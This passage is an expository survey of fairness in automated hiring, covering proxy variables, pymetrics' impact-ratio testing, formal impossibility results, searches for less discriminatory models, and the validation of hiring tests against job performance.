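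The most familiar precaution is blinding, or withholding race and sex from the model. Pymetrics did this and also left out obvious proxies such as postcodes. Less obvious proxies can still reveal an applicant's sex or race, especially in combination. For example, a résumé might list a degree subject, a sport and a year out of work, each twice as common among women as among men. If half of all applicants are women and the three details are otherwise unrelated, an applicant with all three is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to be a woman as a man, a probability of 89%. A model trained on decisions that were biased against women can learn to mark down this combination, even though its data have no column for sex. Designers can check for such proxies by training a second model to predict sex from the remaining inputs. If it predicts well, those inputs still contain much of the information that blinding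 was meant to remove.

Deleting the proxies as well is harder, because many of them also help to predict the target. Barocas and Selbst described a vendor, Evolv, which found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon employees would leave. Evolv dropped the measure because residential segregation links distance to race, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely an input must be linked to a protected group to be worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

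*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a way to correct decisions that depend directly on sex, race or age. One dataset held US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. The method changed each person's sex, race and age group to those of the favoured groups, recalculated the score, and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below the legal benchmark. The method treated education, working hours and type of employer as legitimate merit, but these were correlated with the protected characteristics. Income data cannot show how large this effect is in hiring, but the same difficulty arises wherever groups differ in schooling or work history.

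Proxies can therefore cause trouble whether or not the model is accurate. A postcode may help a model reproduce a manager's prejudice, in which case the model is wrong about who does good work. Or commuting distance may correctly predict who will leave, in which case the inequality lies in where people can afford to live. Barocas and Selbst thought that disparate-impact law could deal more easily with inaccurate models, since an employer has to show that its scores predict performance. Even that safeguard can fail if the validity study relies on the same managers' ratings as the training did, because prejudiced ratings would make a prejudiced model look valid.

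### The objective and the fairness constraint

Training is a search for the model that makes the smallest errors on the examples. Designers can restrict the search to models that also meet a fairness condition. A simple version, with the four-fifths rule as the condition, is:

minimise over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

subject to:  min₉ s₉(f, t) / max₉ s₉(f, t) ≥ 0.8

In the first line, f is a candidate model, xᵢ is the game record of person i, and f(xᵢ) is the score the model gives that person. The label yᵢ is 1 for someone in the in group and 0 for someone in the out group. The function ℓ, called the loss, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label, and the first line averages this penalty over all n people. In the second line, the subscript 9 stands for a demographic group, and s₉(f, t) is the share of that group whose scores reach the cut-off t. The fraction is the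 impact ratio of the group with the lowest selection rate.

Merit appears only in the first line, as agreement with the labels, and fairness only in the second, as similar pass rates. A model with a ratio of 0.81 meets the condition as fully as one with a ratio of 1. Designers who want to keep narrowing the gap can instead add a penalty for it to the first line, multiplied by a number λ. A larger λ means they accept more disagreement with the labels to get a smaller gap.

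Pymetrics approached the constrained version by trial and error. In a 2023 white paper, it wrote that it "proactively" removes bias from each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. According to Wilson and colleagues, a program trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two sets of examples, on the in group and the out group. The program tried different combinations of features to find the most predictive and least biased. It then applied each model to a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group. A model failed if its impact ratio fell below 0.8. If no combination gave an acceptable model, the analyst could go back to the client and reconsider which employees should serve as examples. If several models passed and were equally valid, the data scientist should choose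 the least biased, according to pymetrics documents that Wilson and colleagues quoted.

Suppose 45 of a client's 50 chosen employees are men, and men on average play one of the games faster. The first model will probably reward speed, and fewer women in the bias group will pass. The search can then drop speed and rely on other features. This changes who passes, but the labels stay the same, so the model still rewards resemblance to those 50 employees in other respects.

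The auditors tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the in-group. Each time, either the program found a model that met the standard or the process could not continue. But nothing in the code stopped a data scientist from skipping the tests and uploading a model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to prevent that.

The constraint protects only the groups that its designers list. Pymetrics's standard test compared two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories, though clients could ask for more. It would therefore miss bias against older applicants, and it could miss bias against a combination of groups. Suppose equal numbers of white women, Black men, white men and Black women apply, and a model passes 60% of the white women and Black men but only 40% of the white men and Black women. Men, women, Black people and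 white people would all have a pass rate of 50%.

Passing the test in advance also does not guarantee equal results later, because applicants for a particular job may differ from the bias group. Bommasani and colleagues found ratios below 0.8 among real applicants for some positions.

### Protected data in testing, training and decisions

Designers need data on applicants' race to calculate an impact ratio by race, but they may be accused of treating applicants differently if they use it. Kelly Trindel of pymetrics wrote that compliance experts consider a hiring procedure fair only if it involves neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, called this a paradox, because avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring protected characteristics, while avoiding disparate impact means considering them. Asking at what stage the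 designer uses the data makes the conflict easier to manage.

An employer that uses race only for testing compares a finished model's pass rates across racial groups. This comparison can reveal a problem but does not affect anyone's score. A designer who uses race in training shapes the model with it, perhaps through a constraint like the one above or by altering the training data beforehand, the remedy Cofone favours. The finished model can then score applicants without data on their race. A system that uses race in the decision itself needs that data for each applicant, for example to apply a lower pass mark to one group, which the 1991 Act forbids for employment tests.

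Pymetrics kept race and sex out of the features and used them only to evaluate models. But when a model failed the evaluation, Pymetrics searched for other features, so the protected data helped determine which model was used on applicants. The method is therefore in effect somewhere between testing and training. Wilson and colleagues gave a practical reason for evaluating after training: many methods that correct a model earlier need demographic data on everyone in the training set, and an employer may not want to disclose that about its staff. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion may make such a search legally riskier than it was in 2020.

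Using protected data in training can also help or harm individual applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Suppose a designer requires equal pass rates for men and women, but the finished model must score applicants without using their sex as an input. The model may meet the requirement by adding points for a degree subject that more women than men have studied, even if the subject is irrelevant to the job. A man with that degree would benefit, and a woman with a different degree could lose her place to him.

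### The cut-off and the recruiter's screen

A score affects an applicant only once someone sets a cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues reported a cut-off of 0.5. Wilson and colleagues described the usual cut-offs as the 50th and 70th percentiles, meaning scores higher than those of 50% or 70% of some comparison group. The two accounts may describe the same scale, since Bommasani and colleagues also referred to the scores as percentiles. If so, the comparison group was probably not the applicants for the position, because on average well over half of them passed. A percentile cut-off defines merit relative to the comparison group, so when the cut-off is the 50th percentile, someone at the 49th fails even if everyone in the group could do the job.

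The choice of cut-off can also determine whether a model passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation (a measure of spread), and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than group A's. This difference is small, but the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls as the cut-off rises.

| Share of group A that passes | Share of group B that passes | Impact ratio |
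|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 23.4% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

The same model satisfies the rule at the first cut-off and fails it at the other two. Pymetrics tested final models at both the 50th and the 70th percentile, which would catch a failure like that in the second row but might not catch the one in the third, where a recruiter has time to interview only the top tenth.

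Recruiters did not necessarily see the score. Pymetrics usually sorted people into "Highly Recommended", "Recommended" and "Not Recommended", which some clients saw as green, yellow and red in their applicant tracking software. With a cut-off of 0.5, an applicant who scored 0.49 got the same label as one who scored 0.05, and a different label from one who scored 0.51. The labels also make a measure of resemblance look like advice about a person's suitability. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how managers used the recommendations, and the research they cite on human review is mixed. Some studies found that following an algorithm led to better or less conventional hires, while Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) found that human judgments were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

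### Language models and unstated targets

A recruiter who asks a language model to rate a résumé out of ten does not have to choose a target variable for the model to predict. The rating still depends on some standard of what makes a good applicant, which comes from the model's original training, its later training and the recruiter's request.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which probably includes job adverts, career advice and reference letters. The model learns what people tend to write about a "strong candidate", which may differ from what makes someone good at a job. It can also learn stereotypes. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found human-like biases in the word associations a program had learned from ordinary text.

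Developers then train the model to give helpful and acceptable answers, typically using example answers, ratings of its responses and written principles. This can teach it to refuse an openly racist request or to avoid mentioning an applicant's sex. But the people who rate a response to a hiring question generally do not know how the applicant later performed, so the training rewards an assessment that looks reasonable, whether or not it is correct.

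The employer or its software vendor adds the last set of norms in the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each résumé. An instruction to prefer "a steady career" could bring back the employment-gap filter even if no one wrote a rule about gaps. If the prompt lists "culture fit" as a criterion, the model has to infer what the company's culture is and who would fit it. An instruction to "be fair" is also ambiguous, because it could mean ignoring an applicant's background or making allowances for it.

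Adding "do not discriminate" to the prompt does not create a constraint like the one in the formula. A model that reads one résumé at a time has no selection rates to compare, so it cannot adjust them. The instruction may change how the model treats a particular applicant, but the employer still has to collect the scores and calculate the ratios separately. Nobody has established that a score of seven corresponds to any level of performance, although an employer can easily make it the pass mark. The model may explain its score fluently, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reveal what produced the score.

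Some of these differences disappear if an employer trains a language model further on its own past hiring decisions. The model then has a target to predict again, but that target includes any prejudice in those decisions. Otherwise, much of how the model scores merit depends on a developer that was not designing a hiring test. When the developer releases a new version, the scores can change even if the employer's prompt stays the same, and earlier test results may no longer apply.

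## What formal results show about satisfying several norms at once

Non-discrimination can be expressed as a constraint on the impact ratio, as pymetrics did, but computer scientists have proposed several other formulas. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that some of the most appealing ones cannot all be satisfied at once whenever one group of applicants contains a larger share of qualified people than another and the hiring system makes mistakes. The proofs use little more than arithmetic and apply to human recruiters as much as to software.

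### Four definitions of a fair screener

Let G be an applicant's group, A or B. Let Y be 1 if she is qualified and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the screener selects her and 0 if not. Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the screener selects an applicant, given that she belongs to group A.

Equal selection rates require the same share of each group to get through, whatever their qualifications:

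P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

This amounts to an impact ratio of 1. It resembles the ban on unjustified exclusion, but gives the employer no chance to justify a gap.

Equal error rates compare only people who are alike in merit:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first line concerns the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the screener selects. The second concerns the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects. The closest norm is equal treatment, on average, of people with the same qualifications.

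Equal predictive value starts from the people selected and requires the same share of them to be qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This is closest to selection on merit, since a recommendation is then equally strong evidence that an applicant is qualified, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that specialists in psychological and educational testing already use a related condition, calibration, to check tests for bias. A score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group.

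Counterfactual fairness concerns a single applicant. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group:

P(D_A(U) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D_B(U) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

X is what the employer observes about her, and U is everything about her that her group did not cause. D_B(U) is the decision she would have received as a member of group B with the same U. This requirement resembles the ban on disparate treatment but goes further, because changing her group also changes whatever her group caused. Kusner and colleagues gave the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, they pay too much, even though the insurer ignores race. Similarly, the woman who left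 work to look after a parent might not have done so as a man, so changing the name on her résumé to a man's while keeping the gap is not enough.

None of these definitions covers the duty to accommodate disability, which concerns the conditions under which an applicant takes a test.

### One screener, three verdicts

Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 applicants from A and 50 from B are qualified. These shares, 50% and 25%, are the base rates. A screener passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It selects 100 people from A, 80 of them qualified, and 70 from B, 40 of them qualified. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.7. 80% of those selected from A are qualified, but only 57% of those selected from B are.

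The employer could close either gap by treating the groups differently. The 1991 Act forbids separate pass marks by race or sex, but the figures below show what closing each gap would make worse. Each pair lists group A first.

| What the screener equalises | People selected | Impact ratio | Qualified, among those selected | Qualified applicants who pass | Unqualified applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
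| Error rates | 100, 70 | 0.70 | 80%, 57% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Predictive value | 100, 50 | 0.50 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 7% |
| Selection rates | 100, 100 | 1.00 | 80%, 45% | 80%, 90% | 20%, 37% |
| Selection rates and predictive value | 40, 40 | 1.00 | 80%, 80% | 32%, 64% | 8%, 5% |

To raise the predictive value for group B, the screener has to reject 20 more unqualified applicants from B, which lowers the impact ratio to 0.5. To equalise selection rates, it has to accept 30 more people from B, and at most 10 of them can be qualified because it has already selected the other 40 qualified applicants. The much stricter screener in the last row satisfies two equalities, but a qualified applicant from A is half as likely to be selected as a qualified applicant from B.

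### Why no screener can do better

When base rates differ, equal error rates generally lead to unequal selection rates. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the pass rates of qualified and unqualified applicants. In the example, that is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, the gap between 50% and 35%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the screener passes qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a version of this result for a model's inputs. When base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and within the qualified and unqualified separately, also removes everything that predicts who is qualified.

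For predictive value, Chouldechova used this equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the predictive value and p is the base rate. The equation rearranges the definitions of these quantities, so it holds for any screener. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect screener with equal predictive value for both must therefore have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. For example, if the predictive value is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 6.7% in group B.

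Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so a program with equal predictive value had to make unequal errors. A false positive harms a defendant but gets an unqualified job applicant an interview, so in hiring the same mathematics favours the group with the higher base rate.

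Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise unqualified people. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes each group's overall average equal to its base rate, so in the example:

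0.50x + 0.50y = 0.50

0.25x + 0.75y = 0.25

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified applicant scores 0. Any other pair of unequal base rates leads to the same solution. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. More data would not help, because their proof already assumes that the system has the true share of qualified people for every combination of inputs.

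### How much room the theorems leave

These theorems rule out exact equality, but they do not give the size of the remaining gaps, and a gap of two points matters less than one of twenty. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, found a formula for the total. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for applicants as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For such scores, the differences between groups in calibration and in average scores, suitably weighted, always add up to:

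mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

The bracket is group A's share of qualified applicants minus its share of unqualified ones. In the example these shares are 67% and 40%, and the mean squared error of the pass/fail result is 0.153, so the total is 0.153 × 0.267 = 0.041. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only shifts this total from one kind of gap to another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness corrections on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another and increase the total.

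Better accuracy reduces the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin call accuracy and fairness complements. But their formula does not include selection rates. Suppose the employer buys a better test that passes 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants. The total falls to 0.023 and the predictive values move closer together, at 90% and 75%. But the selection rates become 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which can leave the employer with more to explain in court.

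Some researchers have looked for ways around the theorems. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) showed that calibrated scores can sometimes produce decisions with equal error rates. Suppose the system in the example gives a score of 80% to the people it passes from group A and 57% to those it passes from group B, and scores of 20% and 8% respectively to those it rejects. These scores are calibrated within groups, and a single cut-off at 50% gives equal error rates. But the system has to use each applicant's group to calculate the score, and a recruiter who sees the scores has a reason to prefer group A.

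*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people decide whether to gain a qualification partly based on how employers select candidates, a suitable selection rule can make equal error rates and equal predictive value possible together. By Chouldechova's equation, an imperfect rule can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. A licensing body or a very large employer might be able to change base rates this way, but a company filling one analyst job probably could not.

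### When "qualified" is itself a biased measurement

Checking for equal error rates or equal predictive value requires knowing who is qualified, and employers usually rely on a record such as a manager's rating. Suppose 75 people in group B are qualified, but prejudiced managers would have rated 25 of them as unqualified. The screener passes 40 of the 50 whose ability the managers recognise. If it treats the other 25 like everyone else with a poor rating, it passes only 5 of them. In total it passes 45 of the 75 qualified people, or 60%, compared with 80% in group A. The error rates looked equal only because the records were wrong. The real base rates, 50% and 37.5%, are also closer together than the recorded ones, so part of the apparent conflict between the definitions came from the managers' ratings.

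Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, found this problem in real hiring decisions. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable apart from age, but employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and only 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers, and tried the common remedy of equalising callback rates in the training data. Judged by the employers' own decisions, the models appeared to treat the age groups equally, so an auditor who had only those records would have approved them. When the researchers estimated which callback decisions age bias had affected and corrected them, a disparity of roughly ten percentage points appeared. The corrected labels are themselves estimates, and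 a callback is not a measure of job performance.

Selection rates avoid this problem because they can be calculated without knowing who is qualified. Kusner and colleagues went further, arguing that if group membership lowers people's recorded performance through no fault of their own, the employer should predict only the part of that performance that group membership did not cause. The groups then have equal base rates by construction, so equal error rates and equal predictive value no longer conflict.

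This answer needs a causal model, and observation alone rarely settles whether such a model is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also objects that the method assumes the rest of the person stays the same when the category changes. Sex and race influence so much of a life that it may be unclear who the otherwise identical person would be. In practice, if worse schools left some applicants without the mathematics an analyst needs, a counterfactually fair system would score them as if they had gone to better schools, but the employer would still have to teach them the mathematics.

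### Equally accurate models with different gaps

An employer may be able to narrow the gap in selection rates without giving up accuracy, because in practice there are usually many models that are about equally accurate. The original screener classifies 320 of the 400 applicants correctly, and another model could classify just as many correctly while making different mistakes.

| | Original screener | Alternative |
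|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 80 qualified, 20 unqualified | 75 qualified, 15 unqualified |
| Selected from B | 40 qualified, 30 unqualified | 45 qualified, 35 unqualified |
| Qualified, among all selected | 120 of 170 | 120 of 170 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The employer gets the same number of good analysts either way. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises because many training choices, such as the random starting point or the sample of examples, barely affect accuracy but do affect which people the model gets wrong. The alternative here would count as less discriminatory in a disparate-impact case, but it would still fail the test of equal error rates, since it passes 90% of the qualified applicants from B and 75% of those from A.

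Multiplicity also makes it harder to justify a rejection to an individual applicant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses what earlier researchers called a "crisis of justifiability", in which a person rejected by one model may learn that an equally accurate model would have accepted her. The employer can justify using a model with that level of accuracy, but has no good reason to give her for choosing that model over the other.

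For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, changing only the random elements of training. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. But they used samples of only 3,000 people and expect models trained on larger datasets to differ less.

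### The case for a duty to search

When better models may be available, courts normally leave the search for them to the rejected applicant. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the employer should have to search before it uses a model. The employer has the data and the engineers, and it already compares many versions to find the most accurate one, so recording the gap for each version would add little work. They also argue that a model can hardly be "necessary" to the business if a reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one with a smaller gap. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, decided soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required employers to show that they had no acceptable alternative, but the proposal would still require more of employers than most courts have.

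Their main practical evidence comes from lending. Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried other training settings and subsets of the model's inputs, and found several models with smaller gaps. Their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's, which the monitor regarded as good enough. Upstart replied that the alternatives would reduce accuracy unacceptably and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. After almost two years of cooperation, the two sides still disagreed about how to decide whether two models perform equally well.

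Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examined objections an employer might raise, including that a smaller gap necessarily reduces accuracy. They proved that this is true only when accuracy is above a threshold, which depends on the base rates and the sizes of the groups. In the example, a perfect screener would select 100 people from A and 50 from B. The way to close that gap that is least harmful to accuracy is to add 50 of B's 150 unqualified applicants, who make up a fifth of all 250 unqualified applicants. If an employer scores a screener by the share of qualified people it passes minus the share of unqualified people it passes, this one scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the original scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A screener that is as useful as the original and has no gap is therefore mathematically possible, though the employer's data may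 not be good enough to build it.

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also found an efficient way to get very close when the employer has full information about the applicants. An employer might still object that the search could go on forever, but this difficulty matters little if the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better.

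The objection that most troubles Laufer and colleagues concerns evidence. An applicant who has seen the employer's data can always construct a rule that looks better on those data. The rule could select exactly the people marked as good in the training records and accept everyone in the later pool of applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap between groups in the second, but it would be useless for hiring. Developers normally expose such tricks by testing a model on data they did not use to build it. In court there may be no such data left, and the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Laufer and colleagues conclude that judges will have to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better in future, and that no formula can replace that judgment.

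They also simulated a search by retraining a model up to 100 times, choosing the version with the smallest gap on one set of data, and testing it on another. On income data from the US census, this reduced the gap by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the chosen model was also slightly more useful, but with logistic regression it was less useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement. The chosen model was often not the best of the 100 on the new data. A company can therefore search honestly and still reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so treating every such rejection as evidence of bad faith would be unfair.

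### How much searching is enough

Hays and colleagues proposed a rule for when a company can stop training new models. After training each model, the company calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from training one more. It stops once even that improvement would be worth less than the cost of another model, and it can show the calculation to a court. In their experiments, each extra model after about the 60th would have narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. They estimated that training all their models, about four million, would cost $165 on rented servers. But the rule applies only to repetitions of the same training procedure. Different inputs or a different definition of a good employee might help more, and the company still has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth.

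Work from 2026 has made it more practical to search for less discriminatory models but has not settled what the search should aim for. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a statistical test for whether any less discriminatory alternative exists, even when outcomes are known only for the people selected. Its definition requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately, whereas Laufer and colleagues compare overall accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that it is generally infeasible to list every equally accurate model, and that one picked at random may be much more discriminatory than the best. Companies that choose a model without checking the gap between groups are in effect picking at random, so they run this risk.

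Lenders have more experience with such searches than employers. According to interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), some lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance, while others search far less thoroughly. Participants partly blamed regulators, who had not specified how to test for disparities. Employers also have to consider the objection in the June 2026 opinion to changes meant to alter the racial balance. Black and colleagues had argued that comparing models is lawful because it involves no decision about any individual based on race.

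### Which norm should yield

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend how to resolve the conflicts they had proved, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A proof can show that an employer must accept some inequality, but which inequality to accept depends on what the decision is for and who is harmed by its mistakes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. An early résumé filter is such a test, and its worst mistake is to reject a capable person whom a later interview would have identified. Predictive value matters more when the software's recommendation effectively decides who gets the job. It also affects recruiters, who have an incentive to discount recommendations for everyone in a group if they notice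 that recommended applicants from that group do worse. The case for equal selection rates is strongest where the records of who is qualified are least trustworthy.

The reason base rates differ also matters. If fewer people in group B are qualified because they had worse schools, equal error rates leave the effects of that injustice in place. Equal selection rates would require the employer to help correct an injustice it may have had no part in. People who agree on every number in the example can still disagree about whether this requirement is fair.

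US law does not require any of these equalities. Under the established reading of Title VII, an employer can defend an impact ratio of 0.7 with evidence that its scores are job-related. Merit therefore takes priority over equal selection rates, but only if the employer can show that its screener measures merit.

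## Studies of whether the scores pick out good workers

An employer that has to justify a gap between groups needs evidence that its scores relate to the work. Industrial psychologists have spent decades developing ways to produce such evidence for written tests and interviews, and their methods apply equally well to software. But most field studies of hiring software measure whether people stay in a job or whether the firm would have hired them anyway, and few measure how well people do the work.

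### From the job to the score

Validation normally begins with a job analysis. For an analyst job, for example, a psychologist watches analysts at work, interviews them and their managers, and lists their tasks, with how often each comes up and how much damage a mistake would do. The list shows which skills a new analyst needs from the start and which the company can teach later. If cleaning data takes a third of the week and giving presentations takes an hour a month, a test that rewards confident speaking emphasizes the wrong skill.

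For content evidence, the psychologist compares the test with that list. A spreadsheet exercise clearly matches it, so the employer can defend the exercise without statistics on performance. A game that measures reaction speed doesn't sample anything an analyst does, so its vendor has to show that people with higher scores later perform better.

The usual measure of this is the correlation, r, which is 0 if scores and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. If both follow bell curves, the chance that someone in the top half of the scores is also in the top half of performers is:

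1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If two workers are chosen at random, the chance that the one with the higher test score is also the better performer is 50% when the correlation between scores and performance is 0, 60% when it is 0.3, and 67% when it is 0.5. A test with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore wrong about many individuals, but it can still save money for a firm that hires thousands of people.

In the most rigorous kind of study, the employer tests every applicant, hires without looking at the scores, and compares the scores with performance a year later. Few employers will ignore a test they have paid for, so many studies test current employees instead and compare the results with their existing performance ratings. This is faster, but current employees have less reason to try hard, and some of the worst performers have already left.

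### The people nobody hired

Both designs leave out the applicants the company rejected, because nobody knows how they would have performed. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Rejecting applicants by score also distorts the correlation between scores and performance among those who were hired. If a company takes only applicants who score above 80 out of 100, its staff differ little in their scores, and differences in their performance will mostly have other causes. The test can then look almost useless even if it screened out hundreds of people who could not have done the job.

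Psychologists correct for this narrowing, known as range restriction, with a formula:

corrected r = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

Here U is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among the people in the study. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25.

| Assumed value of U | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 2.0 | 0.46 |

The same data can therefore support a modest or an impressive claim, depending on a number that the researchers may have had to assume. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviews had systematically overcorrected, applying large corrections even to studies of current employees. Most of these employees had been hired without taking the test, so it could not have narrowed the range of their scores much, and U was probably close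 to 1. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving such studies uncorrected unless there were credible figures for U. They concluded that selection methods are still useful but that their links with performance are "considerably lower than previously thought".

The revision also changed how the methods rank. The structured interview may be the best single predictor of job performance, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article by SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same standard. Psychologists had long regarded tests of general cognitive ability as the best predictor.

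Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the case against correction. Current staff can have a narrow range of test scores even if nobody used the test to choose them, since the company may have selected them on education, which is related to test scores. In that case, the uncorrected correlation is too low. The dispute is hard to settle without the applicants' scores, which a study of current employees does not collect. It is therefore useful to ask for the uncorrected correlation and the value of U when reading a vendor's validity report.

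### Better prediction can widen the gap

Cognitive tests tend to produce larger average differences between racial groups than structured interviews, so the order of the methods also matters for discrimination. Suppose interview scores correlate at 0.40 with performance, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. Suppose also that cognitive test scores correlate at 0.30 with performance, that the gap between the groups is 0.8 standard deviations, and that the two sets of scores are unrelated within each group. The employer sets the cut-off so that 30% of group A passes.

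| Basis of selection | Correlation with performance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Interview alone | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Test alone | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Both, weighted equally | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Adding the test to the interview improves prediction but more than halves the impact ratio. A rejected applicant could reasonably object to the test even though an employer could reasonably want it for its accuracy.

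If the test is the weaker predictor, though, an employer that relies on it alone has little defense, because the interview would be an obvious less discriminatory alternative. The interview's main drawback is its cost, which would matter a great deal under the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion.

### Managers who overrule the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happened when 15 firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or answering calls. The test was an online questionnaire covering computer skills, personality, reasoning and hypothetical work situations. The vendor's algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

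The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it, adjusting for the site and month of hiring. The data covered almost 266,000 hires. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, in a job where the median worker left after 99 days.

Managers often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of either. Managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed for about 6% less time, although the exceptions should have turned out well if managers had noticed something the test had missed. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens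 passed over in favour of yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could have been chance.

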